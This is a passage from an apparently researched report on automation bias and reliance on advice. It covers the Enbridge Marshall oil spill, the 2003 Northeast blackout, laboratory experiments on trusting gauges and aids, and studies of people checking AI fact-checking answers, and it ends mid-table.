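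Operators can distinguish column separation from a large rupture by continuing to pump for a short time. The gap in the oil has a limited volume, so the pressure recovers once the gap is full, whereas with a large rupture the pressure stays low however much oil goes in. A rupture can also cause column separation, because escaping oil leaves a gap in the pipe, so finding column separation does not rule out a leak.

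### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, Enbridge began shutting down Line 6B for a planned ten-hour stop. The pipe ruptured at 17:58 local time, in the last minute of the shutdown procedure, about 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall pumping station. According to NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), alarms appeared at once.

| Local time | Alarms and readings | Response in the control room |
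|---|---|---|
| 17:58 | Invalid pressure, low pressure and an automatic pump shutdown at Marshall | The operator took them for effects of the planned shutdown |
| 18:03 | A five-minute leak alarm, with seven more pressure alarms by then | The leak-detection analyst blamed column separation |
| 04:12 | A five-minute leak alarm, eight minutes after the first restart | A second analyst blamed column separation |
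| 04:16–04:24 | A 20-minute alarm and another five-minute alarm, with almost no pressure beyond Marshall | The analyst and a shift lead told the operator to keep pumping |
| 04:36–04:57 | More alarms, including the two-hour alarm | The operator kept pumping until about 05:03 |
| 07:36–07:42 | Repeated five- and 20-minute alarms during the second restart | The operator tried to start more pumps, then stopped the line at 07:52 |

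The evening leak alarm cleared within minutes, but only because the shutdown had stopped the flow. Both operators at the console stopped worrying about the low pressure, although the pressure at Marshall remained at zero all night.

The night operator took over at about 20:00 and later said that nobody had told him about the alarms. The day operator said he had mentioned the leak alarm. Enbridge did not require a written record of what one shift told the next.

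During the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour towards Marshall, while the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons in total. The pressure beyond Marshall never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

The staff's own calculations suggested a leak. They estimated that about 632 cubic meters had drained out of the line during the shutdown. They had since pumped in about 1,600, and Sarnia had received about 270. Replacing the drained oil would still have left about 700 cubic meters (185,000 gallons) unaccounted for. One shift lead told the on-call supervisor that they had either packed the oil into the line somewhere or put it on the ground. The analyst argued for the first explanation, saying that the oil was filling a long stretch of pipe at low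 pressure.

The supervisor approved a second restart, which began at about 07:20. The Sarnia operator told investigators that he had warned the shift leads and the analyst about a possible leak, but that the analyst dismissed his concern. When the second attempt also failed, the operator at the Line 6B console, whose shift was about to end, told him that it looked like a leak.

The next operator looked back through the pressure records to the previous evening, which nobody had done overnight. He saw the sudden drop at Marshall and told a shift lead. At 10:16 another shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether someone should walk the line. The manager did not think so, because nobody had called to report a spill, and said the control room could try starting the line again.

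At 11:17 a gas utility worker called to report oil in a creek. Enbridge began closing valves on either side of the rupture within a minute, more than 17 hours after the pipe broke. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, noted that the company was still trying to resolve the suspected column separation when the call came.

The NTSB estimated the spill at 843,444 gallons. Enbridge pumped about 683,436 gallons of it, or 81%, into the broken pipe during the two restarts, which together lasted about an hour and a half. The oil reached the Kalamazoo River, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure. By mid-2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

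### The alarm and the analyst's explanation

On the evening of the rupture and during both restarts, the leak alarms correctly indicated that more oil was entering the pipe than the software could account for. The pressure sensors at Marshall were also correct.

The software's displays were misleading. They showed column separation and probably exaggerated it during the first restart. Enbridge had closed the valves at the Niles station, upstream of Marshall, to let an inspection tool pass, but the software was not set up for this and used the wrong pressures. The analyst noticed and corrected the settings around the time the first restart ended.

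The analyst was therefore right to doubt the software. Under Enbridge's flowchart, the analyst should have told the shift lead that the display showed column separation, that the software was unreliable and that the decision to start the line belonged to the operator. Instead, when the shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it false. This implied that there was no leak, when the software was too unreliable to show whether there was one. Under the control room's procedures, staff could also restart the line without senior approval once the alarm had been called false.

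The analyst's colleagues had reasons to believe him. He had worked as an operator for more than 20 years, while the man at the console had done so for three and a half, and the operators had no training in the leak software. Column separation was also a familiar explanation. The analyst estimated that it accounted for three of the five calls he received in a typical shift, and few of the staff had ever experienced a rupture.

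However, those calls came from across Enbridge's whole network. In the previous year, the company had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The land there is fairly flat, rising no more than 100 feet before the next station. A shift lead nevertheless told the supervisor that column separation at Marshall was quite common.

By morning, several people had accepted the same explanation, but their agreement was weak evidence for it because they had heard it from the same analyst. When the supervisor asked about the missing oil, the shift lead brought the analyst into the call to answer. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although he had no authority over anyone on it.

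It was just as unclear who should check the raw data. The NTSB's interviews show that the operator was too busy with his other pipelines to review the pressure history and expected the shift leads and analyst to do it. The analyst said that examining pressures was the operator's job. One of the shift leads checked the records, but only as far back as the 04:00 restart, ten hours after the rupture.

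After the spill, Enbridge added technical specialists to the control room, retrained its staff and installed more flow meters on the line. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, without explaining its cause. That should stop an analyst from proposing a diagnosis and a remedy, but it may not prevent the error made at Marshall, because an analyst who can answer only yes or no has no good way to say that the software can't be trusted either way.

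### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain abnormal pressures or flows within ten minutes, and to keep it shut down until someone had resolved the problem. The rule dated from a 1991 rupture in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, when staff in the Edmonton control room had also blamed column separation and faulty instruments. They kept pumping for more than an hour, and 1.7 million gallons escaped.

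A rule about unexplained alarms can fail once someone offers an explanation. Enbridge had partly guarded against this by also setting a ten-minute limit in its approved procedure for column separation. If the pressure had not recovered by then, the operator had to stop the line and the shift lead had to alert field staff, who would look for a leak. A separate procedure required an immediate shutdown after three or more signs of a leak, and at least three had appeared within five minutes of the rupture.

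During the first restart, a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure. It let staff calculate how long the gap would take to fill and start counting the ten-minute limit only after that. He estimated about 20 minutes, but the line ran for about an hour. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

At the average rate of the two restarts, ten minutes of pumping would have added about 76,000 gallons to the spill. If the staff had followed the rule on the first restart and sent someone to inspect the line before attempting a second, they could have prevented about 600,000 gallons of the release. The inspection would have mattered as much as the shutdown, because the staff did stop the line at 05:03 but restarted it two hours later, relying on the same explanation.

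### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had the opposite problem, because their alarm system gave them no warnings. The blackout that followed affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Estimates cited in the report put the cost in the United States alone at $4 billion to $10 billion.

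FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 14:14. SCADA readings continued to arrive, but the software no longer raised alarms for abnormal ones, and the operators' screens showed no sign of the failure. Over the next 40 minutes, the servers running the software also failed, which automatically alerted the computer staff. They restarted the servers, but this did not restore the alarms, and they did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working.

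Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Operators who knew about the losses could have asked for help or cut power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron to protect everyone else. FirstEnergy's operators made an omission error because they saw no alarms and for most of that time believed the grid was working normally.

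Other companies noticed that something was wrong. At 14:32 American Electric Power, a neighboring utility, called FirstEnergy about a line between the two companies that had briefly switched off and back on. FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. American Electric Power called again at 15:19, after confirming that protective equipment at its substation had operated. FirstEnergy's operator answered that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem.

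More calls followed, including reports from a nuclear plant of voltage disturbances. An operator did not tell the computer staff until about 15:42 that callers were reporting failures the control room's system did not show. The operators had begun to understand the situation, but too late to regain control. Another major line failed at 16:05:57, and the failures spread across the Northeast within minutes.

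A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to provide a second view of the grid. It used a state estimator, a program that combines many imperfect measurements into the most likely picture of the whole network. A second program used that picture to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line.

The estimator had stopped giving usable results at about 12:15 because it had the wrong status for a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. After colleagues discovered this, the estimator failed again because its data did not include the outage of a different line. MISO had it fully working at 16:04, about two minutes before the final cascade began.

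The computers at FirstEnergy and MISO failed on the same afternoon but for unrelated reasons, whereas a shared source misled the crew of Flight 603. Neither control room knew about the other's trouble. Had FirstEnergy's staff known that MISO's model was not working, they would have had little reason to treat the lack of a warning from MISO as reassurance.

*Task force* (2004), *Oil & Gas Journal*'s summary of the conclusions of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, put operator error first among the causes. This is fair for the calls the operators discounted, but less so for the first half hour, when they had no obvious reason to suspect the alarms. The Task Force itself grouped the causes under poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate support from the regional coordinator.

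### When silence is evidence

FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong, and Enbridge's regional manager did the same with the absence of phone calls. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an alarm or a call would have been if something had gone wrong.

Suppose the manager thought there was a 50% chance of a rupture, and that a rupture would have a 90% chance of producing a call to Enbridge by mid-morning. Without a rupture there would be no call. The chance of a rupture, given that nobody had called, would then be

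$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx 0.09 .$$

If a rupture had only a 20% chance of producing a call, the same silence would leave the risk at 44%. FirstEnergy's alarm system was the extreme case because, once the software had stopped, it would be silent whether the grid was sound or failing. Its silence therefore left the risk unchanged.

The manager expected people to smell a spill, and residents around Marshall had been calling 911 about the smell since 21:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched with combustible gas detectors, found nothing and left. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. Nobody called Enbridge, so its control room operators never learned of the complaints.

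Enbridge also received some limited reassurance from the site. At 07:51 an electrician at the Marshall station reported that he had walked around it and found no oil, and he said the same when a shift lead called him at 09:49. His observation was accurate and independent of SCADA, but he had checked only the station, and the break was more than half a mile away. The NTSB recorded these calls in its earlier factual report, but they are hard to reconcile with its final conclusion that nobody in the control room had sought information from the Marshall area.

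The gas worker who finally called Enbridge had seen the oil, and the company acted on the report within a minute. American Electric Power's evidence was of similar quality, since it came from equipment that did not depend on FirstEnergy's computers. But FirstEnergy's operators checked it against their alarm system, the only source in the dispute that had failed.

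## Experiments on what people do when their own evidence is weak

Accident reports give a distorted picture of how often people rely too much on advice. When a pilot with a faulty altimeter asks a controller for the altitude, gets the right figure and lands safely, nobody writes a report. Suppose 1,000 crews ask and follow the answer, which is right for 990 of them. Investigators might look into the other ten cases, and in each they would find a crew that had trusted the controller. Someone who read only those ten reports might conclude that crews should stop asking, even though asking had helped 99% of them.

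Some people in the reports rejected good advice. The captain of Flight 603 dismissed genuine terrain warnings, the Tupolev's crew disobeyed a TCAS command, and the captain of the *Marco Polo* at first disbelieved the rescue operator. People both follow bad advice and reject good advice, but accident reports can't show how often they make each mistake, or what the same people would have done without advice. To find out, researchers have to give similar people right advice, wrong advice or none, in situations where the researchers know the correct answer.

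An experiment on impaired sensing also has to weaken people's own evidence while leaving the advice as good as before, because that is what happens when only the operator's gauge fails. The best-known experiments on automation bias instead gave people working instruments, which many of them didn't use.

### Students with perfect gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of these experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol lined up with a moving target using a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

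Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The other students had only the gauges and map. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

| Events | Number | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
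|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so their total counts those six events as correct. Aviation Today gives the same results as error rates. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

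Even so, the aid did more good than harm. It added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and reduced them by about six on the rest. At those rates, it would have stopped helping if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. This assumes the students would have treated a worse aid the same way, but they might have become more careful.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it less than its performance warranted. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. This illustrates why Lee and See separate trust from reliance. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66.

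Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). In the commentary, Skitka interprets this result the other way round, which doesn't fit the table of correlations. The cause could run in either direction, because students who checked the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In an experiment with 144 students, pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as students working alone. Teaching students about both kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

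### The false engine fire

Students in a simplified simulator have little experience and nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and on one trip the alerting system gave a false engine fire warning. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators that would confirm a real fire.

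Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet the same pilots correctly answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Some pilots also remembered seeing supporting cues that had not been there. This matters for accident reports because investigators often depend on a crew's memory of what they checked. A false memory is one possible explanation for the implausible Loran comparison that the *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer described.

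Every pilot in this experiment had the same alerting system, so the result cannot establish that automation caused the error. Pilots might also have shut down the engine if a colleague had shouted "fire". Aviation Today describes another experiment, by different researchers, in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

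The pilots and students in these experiments all had good instruments available. Their behavior resembles that of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who had a working radar and clear weather. It is weaker evidence of how a crew in cloud would act after checking every instrument and still not knowing their altitude.

### Advice about ice

Pilots have more difficulty checking advice about ice. They may see ice on the windshield or wings, but usually not on the tail, and an autopilot can hide the change in how the aircraft handles. Mistakes are dangerous because a stall caused by ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to one caused by ice on the wings.

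Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft met ice. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed information about the icing, and the third had a command display that showed what to do.

Pilots with either aid handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid's information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Wrong advice did the most harm when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

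One plausible reason is that pilots who see only a diagnosis still have to work out the response, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. A command removes that step, but it also saves time, which is essential for a system such as TCAS.

This is the cockpit experiment closest to the situation of an operator with impaired sensing. The researchers varied the advice and the pilots' familiarity with the icing, but did not compare pilots who could see the ice well with pilots who could not. The experiment therefore measures the harm from wrong advice when sensing is limited, but not whether limited sensing makes people rely on advice more. Its estimate of the harm is also imprecise because each group had only nine pilots.

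### When people know how good their gauges are

Skitka directly varied the accuracy of people's own instruments, though only in hypothetical scenarios. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three levels), and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

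Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for either, and the distance to the airport made no difference. This is the best strategy, although it often fails. If the computer is right 90% of the time, the gauges are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, then the computer will be right in

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx 69\%$$

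of the cases in which they disagree. A pilot who makes the correct choice will still shut down the wrong engine nearly a third of the time.

Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions have usually failed to look at the other evidence, rather than weighed it and dismissed it. The simulator results are consistent with that. But the written version showed the students both readings, stated how reliable each was and gave them nothing else to do. Busy people can also look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, or take it in and discount it, and this test could not detect either.

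Two further versions of the experiment suggested that some apparent deference to computers is really a preference for taking action, whichever source calls for it. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. They chose to shut it down about 68% of the time when the computer called for a shutdown and the gauges looked normal, and about 69% of the time when the gauges indicated trouble and the computer reported none.

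The preference depended on the downside of acting. In a version about a car with a possible engine fault, 69 students tended to choose to stop in a safe neighborhood but showed no preference for stopping in a dangerous one. Enbridge's staff had to interrupt deliveries to stop the line, and they kept looking for reasons to restart it.

### Dots that are hard to see

Operators seldom know exactly how often their gauges are right. In *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), participants experienced the loss of evidence directly. They watched a cloud of 300 moving dots and judged whether the ones moving together were going left or right. When 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, participants were right about 95% of the time. When only 1% or 2% did, participants were right 53% of the time during practice, barely better than guessing.

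An algorithm gave the right direction 70% of the time on both kinds of display, and the researchers told participants this. The advice was therefore just as reliable when people's own evidence had almost disappeared, as it is when only the operator's instrument fails. The best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on the easier displays and always follow it on the harder ones.

In an experiment with 162 students, participants could press a key and wait one second for an algorithm's answer. They asked for it on about 8% of the easier displays. On the harder ones, they asked 40% of the time if they had practised on similar displays and 30% if they had not. They were right to ask more often on the harder displays, but they still asked too rarely. They got 61% of the harder displays right and could have reached about 70% by asking every time.

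When participants did ask for advice, they were right 67% of the time, so they must usually have accepted it. Most of the loss came from not asking. The delay cannot be the whole reason, since in two earlier experiments the advice appeared automatically and people still scored only about 60% on the harder images that came with advice. Liang and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted to improve their own skill. That motive makes sense in a laboratory where the total payment was at most five Australian dollars, but it would make little sense for a pilot flying in cloud.

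Yonah and Kessler (2021), in *They don’t Know Better than I do*, forced people to choose between their own evidence and advice. In the first of five experiments, 106 participants practised on ten clouds of dots and saw after each one how 20 other people had supposedly answered. They then had one chance to win two dollars, and could look at either the dots or the 20 answers, but not both. A person answering alone was right about 67% of the time, and the majority of 20 such people would be right about 91% of the time. Even so, 70 of the 106 chose the dots. Those 70 had been more confident during practice than the participants who chose the group's answers, but no more accurate.

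In another experiment, the practice dots moved entirely at random, so the participants' own evidence was worthless. Their main clue to this was that their practice answers matched the group's only about half the time. More people now chose the group, but 45 out of 101 still chose the dots. Average confidence was about 59 on a 100-point scale, compared with 66 in the first experiment, but Yonah and Kessler found no reliable difference between the experiments after accounting for the source each person chose.

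The final display in that experiment contained a faint signal, so choosing it was less foolish than relying on pure noise. It is more worrying that people remained so confident when they had seen nothing useful. An operator whose instrument fails without any obvious sign could easily feel the same confidence.

### Difficulty is not the same as a broken instrument

Many studies of advice make the task harder instead of impairing one person's evidence, but a harder task may also increase the adviser's error. If the operator's and adviser's typical errors both double, the best weight to give the advice does not change. It rises only if the operator's error grows by a larger factor than the adviser's.

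In two experiments reported in 2007, Francesca Gino and Don Moore found that participants gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received it automatically or had to seek it out. This would explain why people under-use advice in most laboratory tasks and over-use it when their instruments fail.

There is now good reason to doubt the finding. *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* has a page on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data for their joint papers. In November 2024 Moore wrote there that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data, and that a replication had failed to confirm the results. He added that he had never had access to the raw data and did not know what to think about the paper's claims. Until someone reproduces the result, it is poor evidence that difficulty causes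 over-reliance.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice was labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

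In the first experiment, with 530 participants, people moved about 13 percentage points further towards the crowd's advice on hard pictures than on easy ones, and about 17 points further towards the algorithm's. On easy pictures, they relied about 11 points more on the algorithm than on the crowd. The second experiment did not clearly reproduce that preference, but in all three experiments the algorithm's advantage over the crowd was about 4 points larger on hard pictures. Bogert and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. In one, difficulty made no difference to the preference for algorithms, and in the other, people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder.

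In the first two experiments, however, the advice was always the exact number of people in the picture. The best response was to accept it completely, so people who relied more on the algorithm made better decisions. These results show that the label influenced people, but not that they over-relied on the advice.

The third experiment is more informative, because half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave the bad advice about 11 points less weight when it came from the crowd, and more than 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. This drop also depended on how hard the picture was. If the coding in the paper applies to that result, people gave good and bad advice almost the same weight on hard pictures, although Bogert and colleagues do not say so explicitly. That would make sense, because someone looking at 50 people can see that 100 is wrong, but few could tell at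 a glance whether a packed stadium stand holds 2,000 people or 4,000.

### Self-confidence and trust

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that operators' reliance on automation depends on both their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. In their experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, operators tended to use the automatic controls when their trust in the controls exceeded their confidence in running the plant by hand. On this account, a fault in an operator's instruments encourages deference by lowering self-confidence, even if trust in the adviser stays the same.

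Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, found a similar result with human advisers. They trained people on a task to a low, medium or high level and then offered them advice. Participants took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the difference in experience. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely.

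People can usefully compare their own judgment with an adviser's only if they have some idea of how good the adviser is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants judged whether transcripts contained lies, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They switched more often when they were less confident and when the transcript seemed harder. But when they had no information about the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether it was good, mediocre or poor.

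Once the researchers disclosed the AI's accuracy, people relied less on the poor and mediocre versions and about as much as before on the good one. They had apparently been treating an AI of unknown accuracy as a good one. When people didn't know the accuracy, their own confidence determined how often they deferred, and the quality of the advice had no visible effect.

Lee and Moray's account also predicts opposite mistakes depending on whether the operator notices the fault. The crew of F-HJAV knew that their altimeters disagreed, so they lost confidence in them and accepted the controller's figure. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not know that their receiver had lost the satellites, so they kept trusting it and discounted the lookouts' reports.

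### When people ignore good advice

Most experiments on advice find that people use too little of it, as in the data that Bailey and colleagues pooled. *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* reports an even larger shortfall with a computer adviser. In a perceptual task, 36 participants who knew their partner was an algorithm moved an average of 28% of the way towards its answers, and only one moved more than halfway. They knew nothing about how the algorithm answered, so some of this caution was reasonable.

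*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) also found, in both of its studies, that people gave their own information more weight than advice from either humans or AI. Human advice had more influence than AI advice when the two were equally reliable, but not when the advisers' accuracy differed.

People can know an adviser's record and still use its advice poorly. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people looked at students' grades and predicted who had won honors. A simple rule was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned one group that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants deviated from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. They deviated more when they received feedback after each answer, perhaps because it showed them every time the rule failed.

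Participants in these experiments were in a very different position from those in Skitka's simulator experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In most advice experiments, people give their own answer first and have nothing else to do, so following the advice means changing an opinion they already hold. Skitka's students were busy with the joystick, and following the aid spared them from forming an opinion. When Skitka put the computer's report and the gauges side by side, the general preference for the computer disappeared. Workload, and whether people look for themselves before they receive the advice, may therefore matter as much as the quality of their own evidence. None of these experiments varied all three together, so their combined effect is still unknown.

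People may also stop using an aid after it makes mistakes. Bogert and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people wrongly avoided algorithms after seeing them err. Alarms are especially vulnerable, because even an accurate one can be false nearly every time if real faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one shift out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds falsely in 1% of normal shifts. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

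$$\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx 0.9\% .$$

An operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 99% of the time but would miss every real fault the alarm detected, so a quick check may still be well worth making. Enbridge's leak-detection analyst, who routinely attributed alarms to column separation, had learned from a similar record of mostly false alarms.

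False alarms do harm even when people respond to them. In four experiments, Colcombe tested alarms on a cockpit traffic display while participants also did a tracking or memory task. More false alarms made participants perform worse on the other task, so needless interruptions can reduce safety even before a pilot learns to ignore the alarm.

People also tend to discount advice that is far from their own estimate. This is sensible when their instruments work, since a very different figure is probably a mistake. But if an operator's own instrument has failed badly, correct advice will look absurd. That may be why the captain of the *Marco Polo* resisted the rescue operator's advice. Discounting distant advice also doesn't protect operators from advice copied from the broken instrument, because it will be close to their own estimate.

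## Experiments with people who check AI answers

The students in Skitka's experiment had to look away from a joystick task to notice that their computer aid was wrong. For people who check AI answers, looking for mistakes is the job. A fact-checker decides whether a chatbot's sentence is true, and a radiologist compares a program's diagnosis with the scan. Both can usually examine the evidence directly, so their own sensing is not impaired. But they are needed mainly when the AI is wrong, and a checker with high average accuracy may still miss most of those cases.

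### Splitting the results

Researchers measure over-reliance by asking people questions with known answers. Some people answer alone and others get help from an AI. The researchers then compare the two groups' scores separately on the questions the AI got right and the questions it got wrong. They need the unassisted group because questions an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a low score on those questions does not prove that the AI misled anyone.

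Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. These invented figures show what can happen when people see its answers.

| Who answers | Correct where the AI is right (of 900) | Correct where the AI is wrong (of 100) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 675 (75%) | 60 (60%) | 735 (73.5%) |
| People who see the AI's answers | 792 (88%) | 30 (30%) | 822 (82.2%) |
| The AI alone | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 (90%) |

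With assistance, people's average accuracy rises by nearly nine points, but they correct half as many of the AI's mistakes as they did before and are still less accurate than the AI alone. Reporting only the average increase would make the assistance look like a success.

If the AI is right on a share $q$ of the questions, and its help raises people's accuracy by $G$ on those and lowers it by $H$ on the rest, the average changes by

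$$qG-(1-q)H .$$

People gain 13 points when the AI is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, so their average improves whenever the AI is right more than 30/43, or about 70%, of the time. As the AI makes fewer errors, the 30-point loss on those errors becomes harder to see in the average.

Studies define over-reliance differently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that a common definition includes any case where a person adopts a wrong output. However, some of those people would have made the same mistake without the AI. A stricter definition requires accuracy on the AI's errors to fall below the unassisted level, as it does in the table. A looser one also includes cases where the AI's help raises accuracy when the AI is right but not when it is wrong.

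### Checking whether sentences are true

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used the strict definition. The researchers took 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot, Gemini, and already labelled as accurate or inaccurate by trained fact-checkers. They built a second AI model that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time.

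The model checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the same verdict. Its confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences. The model was right about only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several people was right about 71.3%. When the researchers sent those 280 sentences to people and left the rest to the model, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so this figure is probably slightly too high.

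They then tested whether the AI could help people judge whether the 280 difficult sentences were accurate, even though it was worse at this than people were. One group worked alone and nine others each saw a different display, with about 72 people per group. Eight displays showed different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The ninth showed one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

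People working alone were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. With search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, those figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Only this display clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% where the AI was right. Their overall accuracy rose slightly, to 69.8%. Together, these figures imply that raters were right about 45% of the time where the AI was wrong, about 16 points worse than people working alone.

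Raters followed wrong verdicts most when the display also included the reasoning, with or without a confidence score. A verdict with only a confidence score also lowered their accuracy on the AI's errors, but by less. The effects of a verdict alone, or of reasoning without a verdict, could not be distinguished from chance. The opposing arguments and the plain search results made no clear difference on either kind of sentence, perhaps because raters ignored them.

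Neither warnings nor a bonus for accuracy stopped participants from over-relying on the assistant. The researchers had told them that the assistant was still learning and could mislead them, and had labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect.

The harm from the fuller displays is better established than the benefit of showing evidence alone. A benefit this large would appear by chance with a probability of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. In nine independent tests, at least one result this strong would appear by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

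The benefit also disappeared once the raters had gained more practice. By then, people working alone judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, and the evidence no longer helped. The full display with confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0%, because the raters had improved while the quality of the advice had not changed.

Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted the sentences in their test by whether the AI's final verdict was right. An AI can find the right quotation and draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a sentence in the "wrong" group may still come with useful evidence. This may be why people could use the evidence safely when they did not see the verdict.

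### A wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on scientific knowledge, reasoning, long texts, facts and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 people recruited online answered without assistance.

Excluding one set of questions that were too easy for the AI, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of people 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which left little to gain, and the AI's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions those were.

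The researchers tested two forms of help on questions where the AI was unusually unsure. Some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI split the question into smaller tasks, answered the ones it was confident about and asked the person to do the rest. It then combined everything into a final answer. The results cover 122 questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly.

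| Help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Change in points (95% interval) | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | | 19.3% | |
| The AI's top two answers | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |
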